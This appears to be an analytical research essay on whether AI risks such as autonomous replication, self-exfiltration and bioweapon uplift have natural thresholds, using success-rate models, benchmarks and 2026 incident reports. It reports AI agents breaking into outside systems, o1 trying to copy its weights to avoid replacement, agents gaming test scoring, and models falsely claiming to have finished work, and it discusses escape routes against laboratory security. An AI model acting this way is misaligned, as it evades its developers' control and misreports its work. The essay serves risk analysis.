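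OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks agents' success on the company's own research work. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success keep growing at those rates, the success rate will take about 18 months to rise from 20% to 80% on the shorter tasks and about 15 months on the longer ones. METR's steeper fits imply a similar time, about 19 months.

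Estimates differ on how close agents are to reliable success. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he allows for ambiguous or impossible instructions, and on tasks of about nine minutes at Google. He also finds that the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work depends on context that an agent may lack. A model could therefore become reliable on a test well before it is reliable in use. An attacker's work is similarly messy, so METR's figures may suggest too early a date for reliable attacks.

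### A constant chance of failure

Why does success fall as tasks get longer? One simple explanation is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in human working time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. The chance of success is then

p = (1/2)^(t/h).

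The 50% horizon works like a half-life: an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Under this formula, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, or 1.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, models go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length in six or seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The formula fits Opus 4.5 less well, predicting an 80% horizon of 93 minutes when METR measured 27.

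Ord later changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had refitted the data with an extra number, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this as evidence against his original idea. With a k of 0.6, the ratio between the two horizons is 6.6, which implies a gap of about 11 months.

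The three formulas give very different chances of success for a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 93% | 84% | 79% |
| 1 hour 36 minutes | 79% | 70% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 48 hours 10 minutes | 0.1% | 6% | 21% |

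With a flatter curve, a model starts to succeed at a hard task earlier and becomes reliable at it later. That gives developers more warning, provided they run enough attempts to see the early successes. The early successes also help an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts. At a 20% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Retrying helps much less if the model lacks something it needs and fails for the same reason each time, as GPT-5 may have done on the tasks it never completed.

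A falling failure rate might mean that the hardest part of a task tends to come early, or that agents recover from mistakes better once they are under way. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Ord pointed out in his first essay that even if each task has its own constant failure rate, the average rate will appear to fall, because the successes on long tasks come mainly from the easier ones. In that case a single task would follow the steeper curve, and its gap would be closer to six months than to 14.

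Some harmful acts require a success rate well above 80%, for instance when the first mistake would alert a defender. Very little is known about when models will reach that level. Ord notes that METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. If horizons double every four months, the two curves differ by about 17 months on when a model will reach 99% on a given task.

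### A 32-step attack

A test that counts completed steps can show progress before a model finishes the whole task. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

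Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, half of the attack, but models with that average could finish at very different rates. A model that stopped after step 16 every time would never finish. If all the steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model with the same average would finish about 22% of the time. If half its attempts failed at the first step and the other half went all the way, it would finish 50% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to see where attempts end as well as the average. When many attempts end at the same step, that step is blocking the attack, and a model that learns to do it could suddenly start finishing.

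Counting only complete attacks hides those details and can make a small improvement look dramatic. Going from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 doubles the completion rate, but if all the steps were equally hard, the chance of getting each step right would only have to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4%. Long answers on language tests seemed to improve suddenly because the chances of getting each part right multiply in the same way. Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If two models both had a true success rate of 45% and made ten attempts each, they would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the later checkpoint may have improved less than it seems, or not at all.

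The completion rate is the better measure of danger if an attacker gains nothing until the last step. But a model that completes half the steps is already dangerous if the passwords stolen in step 10 are worth something, or if a human hacker can take over when the model gets stuck.

### When the last ability arrives

If a dangerous capability requires several abilities together, a model's success may rise more abruptly, when it gains the last ability it lacks. Suppose an attack requires three abilities, and a model succeeds at the first 95% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If its success rate at the third rises from 5% to 90%, its success rate at the whole attack rises from about 4% to about 77%.

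A small gain in general skill could have a large effect this way, but the whole attack becomes feasible no faster than the third ability improves. If that ability takes two years to become reliable, so does the attack. The change looks sudden mainly to someone who tests only the whole attack or only the first two abilities.

If all the abilities an act needs improve together, success at the whole act climbs somewhat faster than success at each ability, but the climb starts later. On METR's curve for Opus 4.5, with time horizons doubling every four months, a single ability takes about 27 months to go from 20% to 80% success. If each ability succeeds or fails independently, an act that needs three of them takes about 22 months to go from 20% to 80%, and an act that needs ten takes about 20 months. The delay is much larger than the time saved. With ten abilities, the whole act reaches 20% success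 only once each ability has reached about 85%.

A model's abilities rarely improve together. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The gap is wider for work that a computer cannot check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Because of this unevenness, developers can identify the ability that is holding a model back and test it separately. But by the time the model gains that ability, its others may be far stronger than the act requires.

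The puzzle argument depends on the parts being impossible to replace. Suppose a person working with the model in the three-ability example can supply the third part 60% of the time when the model fails at it. The attack then succeeds 53% of the time when the model's own success rate on that part is only 5%, and 82% of the time when that rate rises to 90%. This increase is much smaller than it would be without the person's help, because most of the danger was already present before the model became reliable at the third part.

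A second AI model with different strengths could fill the gap in the same way. Evaluators would miss this danger if they tested a model only on its own, without the help an attacker is likely to have. The argument is therefore weakest for an expert team that needs AI for one part of a job. It is stronger for a novice who cannot tell when the model is wrong, and for an AI system acting without human help, although such a system might still download a tool or pay someone to do what it cannot.

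## Does autonomous replication have a natural threshold?

Autonomous replication is a strong candidate for a natural threshold because a population of copies dies out if its reproduction number, R, is below 1 and can grow if R is above 1.

### The reproduction number

A single copy produces R new copies on average before someone shuts it down or it can no longer pay for its server. Those produce R² between them, and the generation after that has R³. When R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the expected total, counting the first copy, is

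1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

When R is above 1, the terms grow and the sum has no limit.

Averages leave out luck. Even at an R of 2, the first copy might stop before it has produced any others. Mathematicians deal with this by treating the population as a branching process, in which each copy produces a random number of new ones. A common choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes a copy with many independent opportunities to reproduce, each unlikely to succeed. If s is the chance that a population started by one copy never dies out, the first copy produces on average Rs copies whose own lines last forever. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance that it produces none of these is e^(−Rs), so

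s = 1 − e^(−Rs).

When R is 1 or less, the only solution is s = 0, so the population is certain to die out. When R is above 1, there is also a positive solution.

| R | Expected total number of copies | Chance that the population never dies out | Chance of at least 100 copies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 7% |
| 1.01 | no limit | 2% | 9% |
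| 1.1 | no limit | 18% | 19% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | no limit | 80% | 80% |

Survival is more likely if several copies start at once. At an R of 1.1, a single copy's line has an 18% chance of lasting, but with ten independent copies, the chance that at least one line lasts is 86%.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI agents that start other agents. In its simulations, when each agent started three others on average, the populations that escaped control reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations.

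The threshold at R = 1 passes the rescaling test, and we can explain what changes at that point and why. But smooth improvement in a model's skills could raise R from 0.9 to 1.1 without any jump in test scores.

### The same model in different environments

R, the average number of new copies each copy starts, depends on the environment as well as the model. Suppose each copy earns $12 a day, pays $10 a day for its server and runs for 30 days. It saves $60. If a new copy costs $50 to start, R is 1.2. If the price of the server rises to $10.50 a day, each copy saves only $45 and R falls to 0.9. If the price stays at $10 but defenders shut copies down after 20 days, R is 0.8. The model has the same abilities in all three cases, but the population can grow only in the first.

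Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive the threshold in a more general form. In each interval of time, every member of the population tries to add new members and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ members on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its existing members. A population of N therefore changes by N(κq − μ), which is positive only if

q > μ/κ.

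Each copy lasts 1/μ intervals on average, so R equals κq/μ and the condition is the same as R > 1. If each success adds one copy, the model needs a success rate above 20% when defenders remove 20% of copies per interval, and above 40% when they remove 40%. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an R of 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

The threshold therefore depends on the environment, as the boiling point of water depends on pressure, so a company cannot locate it by testing only the model. A model could cross it years after release, without any change to its weights, if computing became cheaper or defenders became slower to respond.

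The speed of takedown can matter more than any property of the model. *AgentWorm* (2026) studies malicious instructions that spread among AI agents people already run, so the instructions multiply rather than the model. It projects the spread through 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, the reproduction number is between 21 and 32. If they clean up half, the same formula gives about 1.6 to 2.4, and the infection still persists. To bring the number below 1, they would have to clean up between two-thirds and four-fifths every cycle.

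### Just below the threshold

Luck makes the two sides of the threshold even harder to tell apart. As the table shows, a single copy leads to at least 100 copies 7% of the time when R is 0.99 and 9% of the time when it is 1.01. Someone who discovered a hundred rogue copies could not tell from the number alone whether R was above or below 1.

Complete records would not help much. If 100 copies produced 95 new ones, the true value of R could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.15, because the number of new copies varies by chance. Investigators would need records of thousands of copies to tell 0.95 from 1.05 with confidence, and by then the environment might have changed.

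Populations just below the threshold are also dangerous, because they can do a lot of damage before they die out and some copies may find better ways to spread. A single copy leads to 100 copies on average at an R of 0.99 but only 2 at an R of 0.5, so the population at 0.99 has fifty times as many chances to find an improvement that lifts R above 1. The risk therefore rises steeply before R reaches 1.

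### Copies that work together

The discussion so far has assumed that each copy works alone. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they shared discoveries about vulnerabilities on their own message board. Crawley and Tanaka worked out what could happen if a population of copies pooled its efforts in this way.

In one model, a group of AI copies tries to add new copies by searching through a branching tree of possible actions. A larger group can search further, so it is more likely to succeed, though with diminishing returns. Suppose a success adds one new copy for each existing one and defenders remove 40% of copies per interval, so the group has to succeed more than 40% of the time to grow. If a single copy succeeds 10% of the time and each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by a tenth, a group of 8 succeeds 34% of the time and shrinks, while a group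 of 16 succeeds 41% of the time and grows.

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. It creates a second natural threshold, in population size. A safety test could find that a handful of agents always dies out, even though a larger group of the same agents would grow. With better models, smaller groups can grow. In the example, if a single copy succeeds 20% of the time, a group of 8 succeeds 42% of the time and can grow.

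Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not offer it as a forecast. They assume that the population never runs short of targets and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. If defenders noticed large groups sooner, losses would also rise with size, and the critical size could move up or disappear.

### Testing the parts

Evaluators cannot measure R for a rogue population without creating one, so they mostly test the skills that replication requires. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for these skills in 2024, calling the capability "self-proliferation", and OpenAI ran similar tests on its own models. Researchers at Fudan University reviewed these early tests in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The developers had commonly reported that their systems lacked the creativity, planning, problem-solving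 and persistence to complete even some of the component tasks.

*RepliBench*, a larger set of tests published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a working copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running while people try to regain control. It has 20 families of tasks, most in several versions of increasing difficulty. In one family, an agent must open an account with a simulated cloud provider. In another, it must set up a copy of itself on a network of machines, and the test checks whether the copy can do the same.

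AISI tested seven frontier models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of them when AISI counted only the hardest versions. A score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 7% of them would score 50%, so a model with a high score could still fail on most attempts.

The models did best at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as using the websites of computing providers. They failed completely at an identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get past realistic protections on model weights. AISI expected better image generation to help with the identity check soon. Some results may understate what the models could do, because models sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or claimed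 to have finished when they had done nothing.

According to AISI, a model that fails some of the tasks in these tests probably can't replicate autonomously, but a model that passes them all might still be unable to put them together. Estimating R from the scores is even harder, because R also depends on how many attempts a copy can make and how long it lasts. A copy that makes 50 attempts with a 3% chance of success each will produce 1.5 new copies on average. But if replication requires a step that the model can never do, and nobody else does it for the model, R is zero however well the model does the rest.

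AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models' performance on simplified self-replication tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, reports that the best success rate on these tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, and that AISI saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. The rise is fast but does not reveal a natural threshold, because it could have taken R from 0.01 to 0.1 or from 0.5 to 5.

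### The claim that models had crossed a red line

Many statements about AI safety hold that AI systems should never be able to copy themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that international consensus statements commonly list self-replication among a few "red lines", and that OpenAI's guidelines counted self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also tracked autonomous replication as a capability that would require safeguards.

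Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced in December 2024 that two models had already crossed the line into self-replication. Anyone could download the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion), and more capable models existed at the time. The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, then told it to replicate itself on the same device. They counted a trial as a success if the system created a separate copy that had the same functions and stayed running. Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10.

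The task took some planning, sometimes more than 30 steps. The systems often worked around errors without help, but they also made basic mistakes. In one failed trial, a system identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the server running its own model. In some of its failed trials, Llama did not take into account that a working copy needs a running model. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 80%.

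In two further demonstrations, a system told its copy to make another copy, and a system copied itself before a shutdown. The researchers had arranged both behaviours, by including them in the instructions or by adding code that warned the system and told it to replicate. The demonstrations are therefore evidence that the systems were able to spread, but not that they were inclined to.

The test was easy to pass because the researchers supplied most of what a rogue copy would have to find. The system's files, including its weights, were in the folder where it started work, and the machine had room for a second copy. The system didn't have to earn money or get past any security, and nobody tried to shut the copy down. In an earlier experiment the team did get copies running on a second machine, but that machine was also theirs and was on a local network. The main experiment tested an easy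 version of one of the four parts in RepliBench.

One critical post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, notes that Pan and colleagues' result fell short of METR's threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", though it accepts that the systems copied themselves and adapted to errors. METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication addresses the harder problem of whether a population of copies could sustain itself, which depends on whether R can exceed 1 in the real world. Pan and colleagues showed that a model could make a copy under favourable conditions, so R could be above zero.

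A red line at a system's first copy of itself comes too early for a policy meant to prevent uncontrolled growth. Computer viruses began copying themselves decades ago, and most of them died out or stayed manageable. The first copy still marks a difference in kind, because a system that can never copy itself cannot start a population, and it might be useful as a warning.

Researchers can set any number of cut points between the first copy and a self-sustaining population. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, sorts self-replication into levels because copying a file on one machine is much easier and less risky than copying it to another. Eight frontier models completed 26 of 40 attempts between them, and none got beyond level 2 on either of the benchmark's two scales. Whether these models "can self-replicate" depends on which level someone picks as the cut point.

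An agent can also be copied without copying the model it runs on. Pan and colleagues chose downloadable models because a copy of an agent that relies on OpenAI's servers would stop working if OpenAI cut it off. But such an agent is far easier to copy. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the text files that define some popular agents take up only about 50 kilobytes, while a large model's weights can take up 100 gigabytes, two million times as much. Such small copies could spread quickly, but they would all stop working if a company shut off the model they share. If the chance of that is 5% in each generation, the population has only about an 8% chance of lasting 50 generations, however high its R is otherwise.

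### Whole chains of copies

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that losing control of AI would require systems to combine abilities in sequence over long periods in the real world, which systems at the time could not do. In tests later that year, models combined the steps of replication, but only in simplified settings.

Palisade's tests, published in May, required an agent to break into another computer and start a working copy there. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Models that run only on their developers' servers cannot access their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. The agents had to find the weaknesses themselves, but the researchers told them which machines to attack, and those machines had weak defences.

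Palisade also built a simulator that extends these results to an unlimited supply of targets. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks copies would be detected because each one sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network when it spreads. That would lower R for large models, because their copies would not last long.

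*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a program built around a smaller model that runs on a single graphics processor. In an isolated virtual network, individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept retrying difficult targets until an attack succeeded. Retrying allows R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, to exceed 1 even when the success rate is low. This works only if failed attempts use few resources and don't alert anyone, which is more likely in a test network than in a company with a security team.

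Anthropic looked at even cheaper hardware in October 2026. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, and it ran, but slowly. In the second, they released a self-copying program on a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but could not link them. Anthropic estimated that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at the same rate.

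Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software launched the programs, that they were instructed to spread, and that the target machines had no password. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* also reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. The experiment therefore shows that a model can complete the chain on undefended machines. Even if small models match that result, as forecast, they may not spread in the wild.

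The experiment found that R can rise while a model stays the same. When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If everything else stayed equal, that change would raise an R of 0.6 to about 1.1, an increase that a test of only the first generation would miss.

Anthropic expects such a population to spread slowly, doubling every few days, but to be hard to eliminate. A slow population can have a higher R than a fast one if its copies last longer. Suppose copies reproduce at a steady rate, and the population would double in time T if nobody removed any. It grows only if the average copy lasts longer than T/ln 2, or about 1.44T. For Palisade's upper limit of 53 minutes, copies would have to last 76 minutes on average. For a doubling time of four days, they would have to last nearly six days.

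That might be a long time to go unnoticed in a well-monitored data centre, but many owners never check their TV boxes. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices that the outlet reported on in 2025. Its size suggests that infections on such devices can outpace removal even without AI. An AI system could therefore cross the threshold on poorly maintained devices while its R in company networks is still far below 1.

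It remains uncertain how far this evidence supports a real-world threshold. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed, Fudan's and RepliBench, had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also think researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. A realistic test of R would mean releasing copies onto the internet while their owners tried to remove them. Without such a test, evaluators have to combine laboratory success rates with separate estimates of income, computing prices and takedown speed, and a modest error in any of these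 could lead them to place a model on the wrong side of R = 1.

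## Does self-exfiltration have a natural threshold?

A closed model, whose weights stay on its developer's servers, can spread only if the weights first get out. People use "self-exfiltration" for the event of a model taking its own weights out of its developer's control, which has a natural threshold because it has either happened or not. They also use the term for a model's ability to do this, which is a matter of degree because it is the model's chance of succeeding against a given level of security.

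### When the weights leave

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* that when developers worry about a model acting against their intentions, the key question is whether it could steal its own weights. A developer that controls a model can shut it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it, which limits the damage once the developer notices a problem. If the model is running on someone else's server, the developer has to ask the server's owner to do this, and the owner may not cooperate. Copies are easy to make and hard to find, so Leike thinks an escape would probably be impossible to reverse.

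The event passes the rescaling test because the number of complete copies outside the developer's control goes from zero to one, with nothing in between on any scale. The change is unusually sharp because a model's weights are a definite set of files. By contrast, there is no single moment when a company loses its research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the US research organisation RAND, points out that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away.

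Copying a model's weights takes time. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes. One terabyte takes less than three hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second, but about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second, so a limit on outgoing data could give defenders time to stop the copying. A model with half its weights missing would not work, so the copy becomes dangerous only when it is nearly complete.

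Some cases of self-exfiltration are less clear-cut because the escape can be reversed. If a model copied itself to a rented server and the owner deleted the copy within an hour, the model would have escaped, but only temporarily. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, though it does not attribute either leak to the model itself.

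An agent might also persist without taking its weights. A reply to the LessWrong post *But have the weights left the server* suggests that the software around a model could leave the developer's servers and use stolen credentials to keep running the model there. The developer could still switch the model off, but only if it knew it needed to. The developer's control can therefore weaken gradually even if the weights stay on its servers.

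The weights of a model that anyone can download leave the developer's control on the day of release. The agents in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* copied weights of this kind, so their success is only weak evidence that a model could take guarded weights from a laboratory.

### Small chances and many attempts

A model that almost always fails to escape may still succeed eventually. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and N attempts are independent of each other, then

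chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The chance that a model escapes at least once rises smoothly with p, its chance of succeeding on a single attempt, so no value of p marks the point where the model becomes able to escape. A safe value depends on how many attempts the developer expects. To keep the total chance of escape below 1%, p has to stay below about 0.001% for 1,000 attempts and below about 0.00001% for 100,000.

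Developers run their models often enough to make many escape attempts possible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Most agents would presumably never try to escape, so the share that do matters as much as their skill. Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* quotes results from tests in which OpenAI's o1 model found staged memos saying that a new model would replace it, and tried to copy what it took to be its weights in 2% of cases. This is the rate of attempts in an artificial situation, and doesn't measure o1's ability to succeed. But if 2% of 50,000 runs tried to escape, there would be 1,000 attempts, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one escape would be 63%.

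A developer can reduce that chance without making the model less capable. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same type of test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. A 100-fold drop in escape attempts would reduce the 1,000 attempts to 10 and the chance of an escape to about 1%.

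Real attempts are unlikely to be independent because they face the same security, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has a weakness the model can exploit in 1% of attempts, and a 90% chance that it has none. The average chance of escape per attempt is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts now lead to an escape only about 10% of the time. Alert defenders also reduce the chance. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of prompting staff to shut everything down, a model with a 0.1% chance of escape per attempt has only about a 9% chance of escaping before they do, even if it could otherwise make unlimited attempts.

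Agents that learn from each other have the opposite effect. Suppose p starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every 100 failures. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then 99.6%. METR found this kind of cooperation in the Hugging Face incident, where agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others.

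Failed attempts do not always protect a laboratory, because staff may not act on the warning. In the same incident, according to OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity during an earlier run of the tests on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The formula can therefore overstate the risk where staff respond quickly and understate it where agents share discoveries and nobody intervenes.

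Self-exfiltration might have a natural threshold at the point where p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, first rises above zero. If a model had no way of reaching its weights, more attempts would not help. But technical barriers alone cannot guarantee that p is zero, because only one of Leike's three escape routes exploits a weakness in the computer systems. The other two are persuading an employee to copy the weights and tricking one into doing so. A test could not find the threshold either. If a model failed 1,000 times in a row, p could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

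### The same model at two laboratories

A model's chance of escaping depends on the security it faces. RAND's 2024 report grades that security in five levels, based on which attackers a laboratory could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off staff laptops; security reviews by outsiders |
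| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cut points, as RAND calls the categories of attacker behind them "thresholds along a continuum of capabilities, not step changes". Its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

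RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose a model gets past any one layer 10% of the time and has to pass them all in a single attempt. Its chance of escaping per attempt is 1% at a laboratory with two layers, 0.01% with four and 0.000001% with eight. Over 1,000 independent attempts, it would almost certainly escape from the first laboratory, but would have about a 10% chance at the second and a one in 100,000 chance at the third. If a company set its threshold at a 50% chance of escape over those 1,000 attempts, the same model would exceed it at the first laboratory but not at the other two.

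Now suppose a better model gets past each layer 30% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, it would almost certainly escape through four layers and would have about a 6% chance of escaping through eight. As models improve, the success rate stays low at first and then rises quickly, as it did for long answers on language tests. Real levels differ in much more than the number of layers, and a weakness shared by several layers would make all these figures too low. After the July incident, OpenAI similarly concluded that a laboratory needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on each other.

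RAND designed its scale mainly for human thieves, and an AI system would not fit neatly into any category. The report lists 38 attack methods, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. A model might be as good as a state agency at finding software flaws but unable to enter a building. It might also start out on the laboratory's own computers, which would give it some of an insider's advantages. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so a model could succeed through its best method even if it was very bad at most of the others.

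Whether a model can self-exfiltrate depends on the laboratory's security as well as the model's abilities. A test of general hacking skill therefore cannot show whether a model could escape from a particular laboratory, and the answer can change while the model stays the same. According to OpenAI's report, security gaps often appear through human error or several unrelated changes made over days or weeks. A laboratory can also make escape easier, without further training the model, by giving more employees direct access to the weights.

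Leike accepts much of this. He wants developers to measure a model's abilities against their actual security by testing whether it can persuade their own engineers and find flaws in the software that protects their servers. If a model can escape, its developers would then have to show that it is aligned well enough not to seriously try. He considers skill at autonomous replication less urgent for well-secured models because it matters only once a model is out. He thinks this skill is also probably easier to acquire, since many more people could keep a copy running than could steal one from a laboratory.

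Measuring the model separately is still useful, because the result helps a developer decide how much security to build, and the highest levels take a long time to reach. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary work might take years. The first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. According to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, laboratories do not publicly state which level they have reached. Leike points out that any model that does get past stronger security will be more capable, and so able to do more harm.

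### Outside systems, without the weights

In 2026, agents at two laboratories did several things an escaping model would need to do, but none of the known cases involved copying a model's weights.

OpenAI's agents first gained unauthorised access to outside systems, with some reaching the public internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they then compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran commands on dozens of its machines and took private code and data. According to METR, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages joined the attack. They also persisted by keeping a way to send instructions to the machines they had entered and by storing material in someone else's account for several days.

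Later activity came closer to where the weights are kept. On 19 July, agents gained high-level access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some were running on a different model and regained access that earlier agents had obtained, so a way in had outlasted the agents that first found it. Several commenters on the LessWrong post still thought an escape unlikely, because laboratories normally keep weights on separate, better-guarded machines. The post argues that OpenAI should have to prove that no copy left, even if an escape seems unlikely. METR's investigation could not settle whether one did, because it concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

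The incident is also weak evidence about whether the agents could have taken their own weights, because they seem to have had a different goal. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring of their test worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for another way to pass.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its own agents had reached outside systems without authorisation. A reply to the LessWrong post gives a second-hand account of similar incidents at Anthropic, in which models went beyond their test environments but did not break into the rest of the company. Outsiders can check little of this. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that they see only what laboratories choose to disclose about their models' alignment.

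OpenAI was able to stop its agents because they were still running on its servers. It blocked the test on 20 July, locked down the weights of the main model's family by 23 July and stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July. If a working copy had reached somebody else's computer, none of these steps would have stopped it. OpenAI has since promised tighter control of access to model weights.

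## Does help with biological weapons have a natural threshold?

A model that copies itself or escapes carries out the dangerous act on its own. But with biological weapons, a person still has to do much of the work, so the danger depends on who is using the model as well as on what it can do. Policies therefore often define this threshold by uplift, meaning how much access to an AI system raises a person's chance of success.

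### People, chances and harm

Uplift is one part of a multiplication:

expected harm per year = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × average harm from a success.

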